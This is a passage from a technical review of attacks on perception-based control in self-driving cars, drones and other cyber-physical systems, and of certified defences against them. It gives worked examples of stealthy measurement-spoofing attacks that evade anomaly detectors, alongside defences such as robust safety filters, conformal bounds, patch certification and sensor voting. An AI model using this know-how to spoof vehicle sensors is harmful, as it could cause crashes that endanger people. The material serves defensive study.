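The researchers also tested three safeguards that leave perception unchanged. One requires an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking, one limits how quickly the braking command can change, and one slows the car when perception becomes unstable. Slowing down cut motorway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% and made trips 6.8% longer. With all three safeguards, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9%.

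The exact percentages may not be reliable. Ganiuly and colleagues report that the time to a collision never fell below 1.6 s in ordinary runs, yet emergency braking, which should start only below 1.2 s, occurred in 6.1% of them. They also give no separate failure rate for the cruise control. The failure mechanism is more convincing than the rates, because any controller that stops accounting for an obstacle once it is hidden would brake late.

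### Braking for nothing

False braking seems easier to cause than steering a vehicle off course. Wong and colleagues' patches stopped every system they tested but steered none off course. In the controller study, 72.6% of the false obstacles that triggered emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 s.

A sudden stop can injure people in the car behind. Suppose a driver follows 12 m behind the car in the braking example, at the same 15 m/s, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² for a false obstacle. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the two vehicles collide at 6 m/s. A proof that covers only the distance to the obstacle ahead would still hold, because the car hit nothing in front of it. To rule this crash out, the safe set has to include the distance to the vehicle behind, and the proof needs an assumption about false obstacles.

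Requiring three consecutive detections before braking cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. But it also delays braking for a real obstacle that appears suddenly. At ten frames a second, the two extra frames take 0.2 s, in which a car at 15 m/s covers 3 m. An attacker can also keep a false obstacle in view for longer than three frames.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulated test that an attack's duration affected whether the car stopped. Pedestrians wore T-shirts with a flower picture that the researchers had altered to resemble a stop sign to the software. A single pedestrian never made the car stop. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, stopped it in 5 of 10 runs when they walked alongside it, and in none when they stood still. The unaltered flower also stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and plain T-shirts in 1 of 10, so the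 test is stronger evidence that duration matters than that the alteration does.

### Fooled detectors, broken bounds and crashes

An attack on a detector succeeds if the detector's output is wrong. The error bound fails if the perception error exceeds γ. Safety fails if the car leaves the safe set. None of these events implies the next, and the car can leave the safe set even when the bound holds.

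An attack can fool the detector without breaking the bound, because the bound may apply to a later stage. If the controller uses the tracker's estimate, γ should limit the error of that estimate. Two missed detections may then have little effect, since the tracker fills the gap. A designer who measures γ on single detections hasn't bounded the error of the estimate that the controller receives.

A broken bound does not always cause a crash, as the earlier dry-road example showed. A crash can also happen while the bound holds. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s² in the braking example, the car needs 30 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s even with perfect perception. The proof fails in this case because it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows.

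*Off the Rails* (2026) shows that an attack can succeed without raising the collision rate. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch had a 100% success rate against four driving models, and the collision rate of two of them rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one of the models, but no collision rate changed.

To show that a proof's assumption is false, an experiment has to compare the error with γ at the point where the controller receives the estimate. Showing that an attack is dangerous requires letting the car drive. A test without a crash doesn't restore the guarantee, because even if ten attacked runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to the attack tested. RP2 caused no violations in ten runs at 40 km/h, but its redesigned version caused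 violations in all ten.

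## When an anomaly detector cannot reveal a violated bound

An *anomaly detector* compares measurements with expected behaviour and raises an alarm if they differ too much. To defend against these attacks, a car could use one to check the error bound γ while it drives, and stop if the bound fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees: monitor the system for signs that its model of the world is wrong, and disable it if they appear. Anomaly detectors catch many faults and crude attacks, but an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can sometimes push the perception error far past γ without triggering any detector.

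### What a detector can compare

A car on the road cannot compute its perception error, p(z) − Cx, because it has only the estimate p(z), not the true value Cx. Engineers can compute the error on the calibration data, where they have the true values.

A detector can only test whether measurements agree with each other and with a model. It usually predicts the next measurement from earlier measurements, the last command and the known dynamics. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the *residual*, and a large residual triggers an alarm.

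The car in the braking example approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s and takes ten images a second, so the distance should fall by 1.5 m per image. If an attack suddenly adds 10 m to the estimate, the residual jumps to 10 m and the detector raises an alarm. If the attack instead adds 10 m from the first image in which the obstacle appears, true distances of 60 m, 58.5 m and 57 m become estimates of 70 m, 68.5 m and 67 m. Every estimate matches its prediction, because a real obstacle 70 m away would produce the same estimates.

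*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives a general rule for linear systems: an attack is undetectable exactly when some normal operating condition would produce the same measurements. The paper also shows that a detector that follows measurements over time is much harder to mislead than one that checks each moment separately, because the false data must fit the system's dynamics at every instant.

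A designer might settle for a probability that the assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build a monitor for each assumption in a safety proof and combine the monitors' confidences, for instance by multiplying them. If the monitors give 95% for the dynamics and 90% for the perception error, the proof applies with a confidence of about 86%. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle, the combined confidence predicted safety violations. However, their theory treats the real system, including how its sensors respond, as a random draw from a fixed distribution. The confidence therefore doesn't cover an attacker, and neither does a γ computed from ordinary runs.

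### A definition of stealth that covers every detector

In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2024) ask when an attack can evade every anomaly detector. Researchers used to study whether an attack could evade a particular detector, which leaves open whether a better one would catch it.

The system has a camera or lidar, some ordinary sensors and an anomaly detector that receives data from both. The perception error is assumed to be at most γ whenever the state is within a certain distance of the operating point, such as the centre of the lane. The attacker replaces the observation with one that shows a different state, and no perturbation budget limits how much the observation can change.

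The perception map works correctly throughout. If the car is 1 m left of centre and the false image shows it in the centre, the map places it in the centre, to within γ. The estimate is wrong by about 1 m only because the image shows the car in the wrong place.

Every detector has a false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm without an attack, and a detection rate, the probability of an alarm during one. For a detector that ignores the data and raises alarms at random, the two rates are equal. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector does better than a random one, and stealthy up to a margin η (ε in the paper) if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than η. With η = 1%, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate detects the attack at most 6% of the time. The margin applies however long the attack lasts. Under an earlier definition,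 evidence could build up slowly until a detector eventually found the attack.

The smallest possible η is the total variation distance between the measurements with and without the attack. The loss of coverage depends on the same distance, computed for the perception errors instead of the measurements. During a stealthy attack, the distance can be close to 1 for the errors and close to 0 for the measurements, so coverage is almost zero while the detector's data look normal.

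The main result concerns unstable *plants*, where a plant is the physical system being controlled. In an unstable plant, such as a pendulum balanced upright, a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it. Khazraei and colleagues prove that if a linear controller stabilises an unstable linear plant, an attacker can drive the plant's state any distance from the operating point. If γ is small enough, the margin η can be as small as the attacker likes. They prove similar results for nonlinear plants under further conditions.

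### An example with one state variable

Let the state x be a single number, and let the plant follow

x′ = 1.1x + u

where x′ is the state one step later. Without control, a deviation grows by 10% per step. The controller uses the measurement y and sets u = −0.6y. Without an attack, y = x, so x′ = 0.5x and the deviation halves each step.

Now suppose the attacker subtracts an offset s from every measurement, so that y = x − s. The offset starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each step, just as a deviation of the uncontrolled plant would. The next measurement is

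y′ = x′ − s′ = (1.1x − 0.6y) − 1.1s = 1.1y − 0.6y = 0.5y

The apparent state therefore halves each step, exactly as it does without an attack. The true state is the apparent state plus the offset. If it starts at 0.5, it develops as follows:

| Step | Offset | Apparent state | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
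| 25 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| 50 | 1.174 | 0.000 | 1.174 |
| 66 | 5.394 | 0.000 | 5.394 |

The true state falls at first, then grows and passes 5 after 66 steps. The perception error has the same size as the offset. If γ is 0.1, the error exceeds the bound at step 25, but the residual is zero at every step after the first.

Only the first false measurement differs from its predicted value, by 0.01. In a system without noise, a detector that had tracked the state until then could detect this difference. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) describes a related attack that is undetectable when the detector has no separate information about the starting state.

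In practice, noise hides the first step. If random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 act on the state at each step, even the best detector's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by at most 4 percentage points. Waiting doesn't help, because later measurements contain no further trace of the attack. If the attacker starts with an offset of 0.001 instead, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, and the true state takes only 24 more steps to pass 5 (90 instead of 66).

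Adding a secret test signal to the command and checking whether the measurements respond doesn't reveal the attack either. The signal moves the true state, the attacker subtracts the same offset as before, and the apparent state responds as the detector predicts. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, test signals don't reduce the set of undetectable attacks, although they can expose an attacker who merely replays old recordings.

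### Plants that are stable by themselves

If the plant is instead x′ = 0.9x + u and the controller is u = −0.4y, the deviation still halves each step without an attack. But the hidden offset must follow s′ = 0.9s, so it shrinks. After 66 steps, an offset of 0.01 has fallen to about 0.00001, and the true state is back at zero.

The attacker can sustain the offset only by adding to it at each step, and each addition appears in the residual. If the detector tolerates residuals of up to 0.05, a steady addition of that size holds the offset at 0.5 and the true state at 0.4. The attack still does some damage, but only up to a limit. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) computes such limits for systems with several variables and redesigns the controller to reduce them.

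Khazraei and colleagues warn that a plant that doesn't meet their conditions isn't necessarily secure. The attack that produced the false distance of 70 m didn't depend on instability. An error in the distance to a parked car neither grows nor shrinks by itself, so an attacker who introduces it when the car is first detected can leave it unchanged.

### Why tight control can help the attacker

Khazraei and colleagues find that a controller that corrects deviations quickly can make attacks on nonlinear plants easier to hide, although one would expect it to make the system safer.

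The proof compares the system's apparent path with the path it would have taken without the attack. The two paths start slightly apart, and the closed loop then shrinks the gap because the controller treats the traces of an attack like any other disturbance. A controller that shrinks the gap faster leaves less for a detector to find. How fast the true state moves away depends on the plant's instability, which the controller doesn't change.

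A small change to the example shows where the traces come from. Let the plant be x′ = 1.1x + 0.1x² + u, and let the offset again grow as the uncontrolled plant would. The two parts of the state no longer simply add up, because of the square, and this leaves a residual of

0.2 × apparent state × offset

Suppose the offset has reached 2. If tight control keeps the apparent state within 0.01 of zero, the residual is at most 0.004, too small to notice among disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1. The residual rises to 0.2, or two standard deviations, if looser control lets the apparent state drift to 0.5. In the linear example, the residual is zero whatever the controller does.

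The paper's formula for linear plants also gives the attacker a weaker guarantee when γ is large. Khazraei and colleagues add that a large γ is undesirable because it worsens ordinary control. A large γ probably offers little protection, since in the linear case the false measurements follow the same equations as ordinary ones, including the perception errors. The dependence on γ therefore seems to come from the method of proof.

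### A simulated pendulum and a simulated car

In the first simulation, a controller trained by reinforcement learning balanced a 0.3 m pendulum using camera images and angular velocity measurements. In more than 100 five-second runs without an attack, the state stayed within 0.2 of the upright position. The equations in the paper imply that a small deviation in the uncontrolled pendulum doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so it can grow a thousandfold in about two seconds.

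The attack started with offsets of 0.001 in angle and angular velocity, and drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. When the attacker's estimate of the state was accurate to within 0.05, the detector's residual stayed at its normal level. Less accurate estimates made the attack easier to detect. A version that used only the pendulum's equations, with no estimate of its current state, also left the residual at its normal level.

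The second simulation modelled a car keeping its lane at 25 m/s. The system measured the car's sideways position with a camera and its heading with another sensor, and ran at 100 steps a second. The false data began with a sideways offset of 1 mm and a heading offset of 0.001 radians, about 0.06 degrees. A car with a slightly wrong heading drifts sideways at a steady rate, so the sideways offset grows linearly instead of exponentially. At this speed it grows by 2.5 cm a second, or about 75 cm after 30 seconds. The car left the centre of the road on one side, and on the other side when the researchers reversed the sign of the offset.

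They ran the attack 1,000 times against two standard detectors. The χ² detector raises an alarm when the squared residuals are too large. CUSUM adds up small residuals over time and is meant to catch slow changes. Both had a false alarm rate of 5% per step and raised alarms as often during the attack as before it.

At about 100 steps a second, a false alarm rate of 5% per step means about five false alarms a second, so no car could stop at every alarm. A usable detector needs a much higher threshold, which would make it even less sensitive. The simulation covers only two detectors, so the claim about every detector depends on the theorems.

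### What the attacker needs

These results assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system and enough computing power to plan ahead, though the attack itself requires less. It needs the plant's dynamics and, in one version, a running estimate of the state, but not the noise statistics, the value of γ or the inner workings of the perception map.

The attacker also has to control the measurements precisely and continuously. Each false image must show the scene as it would look from a slightly different state, and that state changes at every step. Any other sensor the detector uses must report matching values.

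Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical spoofing, such as injecting points into a lidar scan, can produce the required images. They assume instead that the attacker changes the data inside the vehicle, by tampering with the camera's software or its connection to the controller. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a sticker or a laser can achieve the same result. They also cite a detector that easily caught an attack using black lines painted on the road, and many physical attacks are similarly unsubtle. The closest physical attack is probably D-SLAMSpoof, which gradually moves false points in the lidar scan. But it only had to get past scan-matching software, which is a much weaker requirement than evading every possible detector.

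The theorem shows that a violated bound may never show up in the measurements, but it does not establish that violations usually stay hidden. A designer who relies on a detector has to say which measurements an attacker could falsify and show that the remaining ones would reveal the error.

### What an independent sensor restores

A sensor that the attacker cannot falsify can reveal the attack because it measures the system's true motion. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, studied simulated drones that follow or land on a moving vehicle. When false images push the drone off course, its satellite positioning and inertial sensors register the motion. The researchers conclude that a detector would probably notice the attack unless the attacker falsified those sensors as well. When they falsified the images and the other sensors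 consistently, the attack stayed hidden.

In the one-variable example, suppose a second sensor also measures x, and that its error and the camera's ordinary error are each at most 0.1. Without an attack, the two readings can differ by at most 0.2. The offset passes 0.2 at step 32, when the true state is only about 0.21, and the readings soon differ by more than ordinary error can explain. The second sensor therefore also limits how large a hidden error can become, provided that its own error bound holds under attack.

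The independent sensor has to measure the quantity that the attack falsifies. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors can expose a false position, as in the lidar cross-checks of Nagata and colleagues, but they don't measure the distance to a parked car. In the example with the false 70 m, their readings would be consistent with everything the camera reports. A radar pointed at the obstacle could reveal the error.

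Adding software helps less than adding a sensor. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that an attack hidden from one common type of detector may be visible to another. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) adds a second detector, which reduces the number of stealthy attacks by making the attacker satisfy a further condition. An attacker with enough information about the system and its controller can still satisfy both conditions.

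### After the alarm

A correct alarm prevents harm only if an effective response follows in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes the delay between the start of a hazard and the alarm from the delay between the alarm and an effective response. If each delay is half a second in the braking example, the car travels 7.5 m before the alarm and another 26.25 m before it stops. If an attack hides an obstacle less than 33.75 m ahead, the alarm comes too late to prevent a collision, although it may reduce the impact speed.

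An unstable plant also has a point of no return. Suppose the command in the one-variable example can't exceed 0.3 in either direction. Once the true state is above 3, it grows by more than 0.3 per step, so no command can bring it back. The attack drives the state to this point at step 60. An alarm at step 32 leaves 28 steps to respond, but one at step 62 is too late, even if the system counts as safe until the state reaches 5.

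The response must not depend on the falsified measurements. If the car's backup controller uses the same camera, it receives the same false distance. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) therefore includes the feasibility of the backup among its runtime checks, along with the age of the observations and whether the model still applies.

Switching the system off is rarely an option. Dalrymple and colleagues give the self-driving car as an example of a system that nobody can safely disable while it is in use, and call for a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup might slow the car and pull over, but this also requires some reliable perception. An attacker could also set off the alarm to stop the car. The problem is worst for plants that are unstable without control, because these are the plants in which a hidden error can grow without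 limit, and they also fail when their controller stops.

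## Bounds derived for an attacker instead of for ordinary conditions

An anomaly detector may miss a violated bound, so a designer may want a bound that still holds during an attack. Ordinary driving data can't supply one. The designer has to assume a limit on what the attacker can do and derive the bound from that. Researchers have built guarantees on these assumptions:

- The attacker can change every input value, but none by more than ε.
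- The attacker can change pixels in any way, but only within one small area.
- The attacker can make a sensor report anything, but can do this to only a few sensors.

### A small change to every input value

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, present a safety filter for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from sensor data. At each time step, the filter works as follows:

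1. The system receives an observation that an attacker may have altered. No value has changed by more than the perturbation budget ε, so every value of the unaltered observation lies within ε of the received one.
2. A verification program computes a lower and an upper limit on the network's output over all observations in this range. The estimate that the network would have given without the attack lies between these limits.
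3. The filter widens the range by e, the largest error that the network makes on unaltered observations. This gives a set of possible states that contains the true state.
4. The filter checks whether the controller's command is safe for every state in the set, whatever disturbance acts on the system. If so, it passes the command on. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst case.

A linear perception map makes the second step easy to follow. Suppose it reads an image of 128 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), multiplies each by +0.5 m or −0.5 m and adds up the results. The attacker does most damage by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering all the others by ε. With ε = 0.021, the estimate rises by

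128 × 0.5 × 0.021 ≈ 1.34 m

A change of 0.021 is only about 5 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, but the effects of all 128 pixels add up. If e is 0.5 m, the true distance lies within 1.84 m of the estimate. The car that needs 40 m to stop must then brake at an estimated distance of 41.84 m instead of 40.5 m, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the verification program encloses the network's output between two linear functions and finds their extreme values. The resulting range always contains the true range but may be wider.

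The check in the last step relies on *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbances. Like the control barrier-value function of Jahanshahi and Chen, it gives each state x a value V(x) that is not negative if the system can stay safe from there. With f for the dynamics, as before, the filter computes

Φ(u) = the smallest V(f(s, u, d)) over all possible states s and disturbances d

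and keeps the command u if Φ(u) is not negative.

Rober and colleagues prove that the true state then never leaves the set of states from which safety is possible. The proof requires that, near the edge of this set, the same direction of control helps in every possible state. If a car is known to be near the right edge of the road, steering left is safe whatever its exact position. If it could be at either edge, no single steering command is safe for both positions. ε and e must therefore be small enough to exclude such cases. The system can check this only while it is running, so it may detect partway through a run that the guarantee no longer applies.

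### The runway test

The main test used a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images of only 8 by 16 pixels. An attack with ε = 0.021 drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point when the filter was used. Each step took an average of 0.032 seconds to compute, within the 0.1 seconds available.

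To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories with different starting states and disturbances, and all stayed on the runway. For about 3 m, the set of possible states extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which was safe in every sampled trajectory. Every simulation used the same altered observations, so the results test the mathematics rather than a variety of attacks.

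Because the filter computes a new range at every step, it can limit its caution to places where the network is vulnerable. In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An attack with the same budget caused larger errors where those distances gave poor information about the vehicle's position in one direction, and the filter kept the vehicle farther from the boundary there. An ordinary reachability filter, which assumed the estimate was correct, let some vehicles leave the safe area.

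GUARDIAN would be hard to apply to a full-size car. The usual way to compute V divides the state space into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. The theorem also covers only systems with a single command, such as a steering angle, or systems that split into separate parts with one command each.

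### Control barrier functions with an error bound

Many other safety filters use a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands under which h falls no faster than a rate that shrinks to zero at the edge. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a speed v that it can set directly, and h is its distance from the wall beyond a required gap. The filter could demand

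v ≤ 0.5·h

with v in metres per second and h in metres. With 10 m to spare the robot may drive at 5 m/s, and with 1 m to spare at 0.5 m/s.

If the robot has only an estimate ĥ with an error of at most γ, it can subtract γ first and demand v ≤ 0.5(ĥ − γ). For ĥ = 10 m and γ = 1 m, the limit falls to 4.5 m/s. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this idea to systems with more complicated dynamics. Their condition is

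a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u − γ(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where x̂ is the estimated state, a is the rate at which h would change without a command, b is the effect of the command u on that rate, and α sets how fast h may fall. The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how much an error in the state can distort the other terms. The term with ‖u‖ penalises large commands, because a strong command based on a wrong state can do more harm. If γ·c₂ is at least as large as b, no command improves the left side at all. A large enough error bound can therefore leave the filter with no permitted command.

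The theorem takes γ as given, so its guarantee holds against an attacker only if γ accounts for the attacker. Rober and colleagues gave such a filter the ranges from network verification and compared it with GUARDIAN. They also tested two *robust control barrier functions*, one with a fixed allowance for the largest error and one that adapts the allowance.

The test system had one state variable, which had to stay between −1 and 1. Its sensor was far more vulnerable near −1, where, by the paper's formula, changing the measurement by 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4, compared with only about 0.02 near 1.

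| Filter | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | safe, cautious only at the lower edge | safe |
| Measurement-robust | safe but more cautious | sometimes found no permitted command |
| Robust, fixed allowance | safe but equally cautious at both edges | guarantee covers only an enlarged safe set |
| Robust, adaptive | left the safe set at the lower edge | guarantee covers only an enlarged safe set |

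A guarantee for an enlarged safe set is of little use if the added space contains a wall. But the comparison favors GUARDIAN, because a grid takes little computation in one dimension and, as Rober and colleagues note, the other filters were not designed for attacks. With more state variables, a barrier function may be the only method that is fast enough.

### What ε and the calibration error leave out

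GUARDIAN does not derive e, the error on unaltered observations. Rober and colleagues assume designers can determine it by calibration after training, so e has the weaknesses of any bound measured on ordinary runs. If an attacker waits for low sun, e may be too small even though the image is unaltered.

A small change in a measured bound can decide whether a proof succeeds. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a similar taxiing aircraft. They considered the worst possible sequence of perception errors over 20 seconds but took the largest permitted error from test images. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway with a bound that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but the same controller was unsafe with a bound that covered 99.7%. They found other controller settings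 that were safe at 99.7%, but an attacker could cause errors that exceed that bound too.

The linear example also shows that ε describes a sticker poorly. A sticker that turns three of the 128 pixels from black to white, or the reverse, can shift the estimate by 1.5 m, more than the 1.34 m the attacker can achieve by changing all 128 pixels within the budget. Covering the sticker would require an ε of 1, which would allow the attacker to replace the whole image. Moving a lidar point by tens of metres also exceeds any useful ε.

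A per-value budget of ε fits faint light, weak interference and sensor noise better. It also fits an attacker who alters the data inside the car and wants the images to look normal, although that attacker could exceed ε whenever nobody is looking at them.

### Conformal prediction under small attacks

A designer can also build the budget into the calibration data. Ordinary conformal prediction ranks the calibration errors and picks one near the top as γ. The robust version replaces each error with the largest error that any change within ε could cause on that image, then ranks these worst-case errors. An attack within ε can't raise an image's error above its worst case. If the unaltered image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its worst-case error is equally likely to take any rank, so the error under attack stays within the new γ with at least 95% probability.

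For the linear map, every worst-case error is exactly 1.34 m larger than the ordinary one, so a γ of 0.5 m becomes 1.84 m, the same total as in the GUARDIAN example. But GUARDIAN's guarantee holds only if the network's error never exceeds e, while the conformal bound allows failures in up to 5% of cases.

Jeary and colleagues compute the worst cases with network verification, either during calibration or for each new input. Their method was the first of its kind to cover numerical estimates as well as labels. Exact worst cases are usually too hard to compute for neural networks, and overestimates make γ larger than necessary. *Randomised smoothing*, which averages over many noisy copies of the input, multiplies the computation needed for each image.

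Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, reduce computation time by using networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate L. The worst-case error is then at most L·ε above the ordinary error, a bound that takes almost no extra time to calculate. They judge that earlier methods are either too slow for large problems or give prediction sets too large to use. They also found a mathematical mistake in two earlier papers' guarantees on how far an attack can reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. Their corrected version evaluates coverage on data not used for calibration.

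A designer may want to control quantities other than labels and distances. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that extending the method to other kinds of loss requires finding the worst-case loss for every calibration point, which is itself a certification problem.

Closed-loop distribution shift is a further difficulty for a moving car. An attack on the first image changes the car's route, so the later images may differ from the calibration images even if the attacker does not alter them. Scoring each environment by the largest attacked error at any position in it, in the manner of Dixit and colleagues, would remove the dependence on the route but probably increase γ further.

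### A patch of limited size

Certified patch defences assume that an attacker can change pixels without limit, but only inside one area of known size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser, one such defence, on pictures of German road signs. PatchCleanser covers part of the picture with a black square, called a *mask*, and classifies what remains. It repeats this at 36 overlapping positions, chosen so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

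The software cannot identify that mask. If the 36 labels differ, it tries a second mask in every position alongside each mask whose label differs from the majority. It outputs a minority label only if that label stays the same with every second mask. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

To certify a picture, one takes the unaltered version and checks that the classifier gives the right label with every single mask and every pair of masks, which makes 666 combinations. If it does, no patch of the assumed size can change the final label:

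- Some mask hides the whole patch. With this mask in place, nothing of the attack remains visible, so the label is right whatever the second mask covers.
- A wrong label can come only from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. Adding the mask that hides the patch makes the label right again, so the wrong label doesn't survive.

A wrong majority therefore loses to the right label, and a right majority can't lose to a wrong one.

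Road signs are difficult for PatchCleanser because a mask over the middle can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. With ordinary training, it certified 4.8% of the test pictures for the better of two networks. Saxena and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 60.0% by training the networks on masked pictures. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7% with the defence and 97.9% without it. Under digital patches designed against the undefended network, accuracy was 85.7%, but only the certified 60.0% holds for every possible patch.

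The certificate gives an upper limit on misreadings, which experiments with particular stickers can't provide. An attacker with a single small patch can cause a misreading in at most 40% of pictures like those in the test set. This guarantee is weak for a car that has to stop at every stop sign.

The patch must fit into a square that covers 2.4% of the picture, which is about 9 cm wide if a sign 60 cm across fills the picture. The separate stickers of Eykholt and colleagues don't fit into one such square, and neither does the ring of Ji and colleagues, which runs along the whole edge of the sign. A mask large enough to hide the ring would also hide the sign.

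Results on ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories, are similar. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, report the following figures for PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser:

| Pictures | Area of the patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs, PatchCleanser with masked training | 2.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet, PatchCURE | 0.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, PatchCURE | 2.0% | 53.4% |

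*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with only one round of masks. In its main set-up, six masks hide any patch, and when labels disagree, a label that appears exactly six times wins. But some masks that miss the patch may also give the right label, which then appears more than six times. If the attacker's label appears exactly six times, it satisfies the rule. The paper's theorems about mask coverage don't exclude this case, so the 75.5% needs a further argument before a safety proof can rely on it.

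A car also can't run the PatchCleanser check on the road, because it doesn't have the unaltered picture. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual certificate always fails on a patched picture if the unaltered one was certifiable and the patch has fooled the underlying classifier. Their method combines up to four masks and can certify pictures that already contain a patch. It certified the correct label for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures on which a 0.5% patch had fooled the classifier. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each, while a car may take ten images a second.

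Some methods give a weaker guarantee, promising an alarm instead of a corrected label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects every harmful patch of the assumed size on a certified image. After an alarm, the car needs a response that is safe whatever the sign is.

All these defences classify a picture that already shows the object. They don't cover a patch that stops the car from finding the sign, and they certify the object's label but not its distance.

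### A limited number of false sensors

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, each with an error of at most γ, and an attacker falsifies one of them. The car uses the median, the middle of the three readings. If the false reading lies between the two unaltered ones, it is also within γ of the true distance. If it lies outside them, the median is one of the unaltered readings. The error is therefore at most γ, however extreme the false reading is.

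For a true distance of 40 m and γ = 0.5 m:

| Honest readings | False readings | Median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.8 m and 40.4 m | 60 m | 40.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 39.8 m and 40.4 m | 10 m | 39.8 m | 0.2 m |
| 40.4 m | 60 m and 61 m | 60 m | 20 m |

The median of 2s + 1 sensors tolerates s false ones. If two of three sensors are false, the attacker can choose the median, and its error is no longer bounded. An average would be much worse, since a single false reading can move it any distance.

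The median can also handle a sensor that misses an obstacle, which a distance bound alone can't do. If a sensor reports nothing in a given direction, the car can treat this as a very large distance. The readings 39.8 m, 40.4 m and "nothing" then have a median of 40.4 m.

If the only concern is an obstacle that seems too far away, two sensors are enough. The car uses the shorter distance, which can't exceed the true one by more than γ as long as one of the sensors is uncompromised. However, an attacker can then stop the car by making one sensor report a nearby obstacle. A car that stops whenever either its map or its camera shows a stop sign is likewise using the more cautious of two sources.

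The bound for the unattacked sensors still comes from calibration. If each stays within γ in 95% of ordinary runs, two unattacked sensors both stay within γ in at least 90%. An attacker can also choose a moment when one of them is unreliable, for example by jamming the lidar when low sun blinds the camera. Then only one reading is reliable, even though the attacker has attacked only one sensor.

The least accurate sensor determines the bound. A half-pixel error can make the stereo camera described earlier report an obstacle at 48 m when it is 40 m away. If an attacker also makes the lidar report 100 m, and a radar reports 40.5 m, the median of the three readings is 48 m.

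### Secure state estimation

Most vehicles don't have three sensors for every quantity, but they can combine different measurements over time using the known dynamics. *Secure state estimation* looks for a state that fits the measurements of all but at most s sensors. Without noise, this state is unique if the measurements still determine it after any 2s sensors are removed. If two states both fit, each conflicts with at most s sensors, so both fit the measurements of all but at most 2s sensors. Those remaining measurements determine the state, so the two states must be the same. With three range sensors and s = 1, the condition holds because any one sensor determines the distance.

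The search can take a lot of computation. A simple program may have to try 15,504 combinations to find 5 false sensors among 20. The condition also fails for many useful quantities, such as the distance to a parked car, which only some of a car's sensors measure.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems*, apply this approach to a drone with a lidar and several other sensors, some of which an attacker may falsify. The drone knows a map of its surroundings, and the honest sensors together determine its state. The method works as follows:

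1. The software computes several state estimates, each from a different group of sensors.
2. For each estimate, it uses the map to predict what the lidar should measure from that position.
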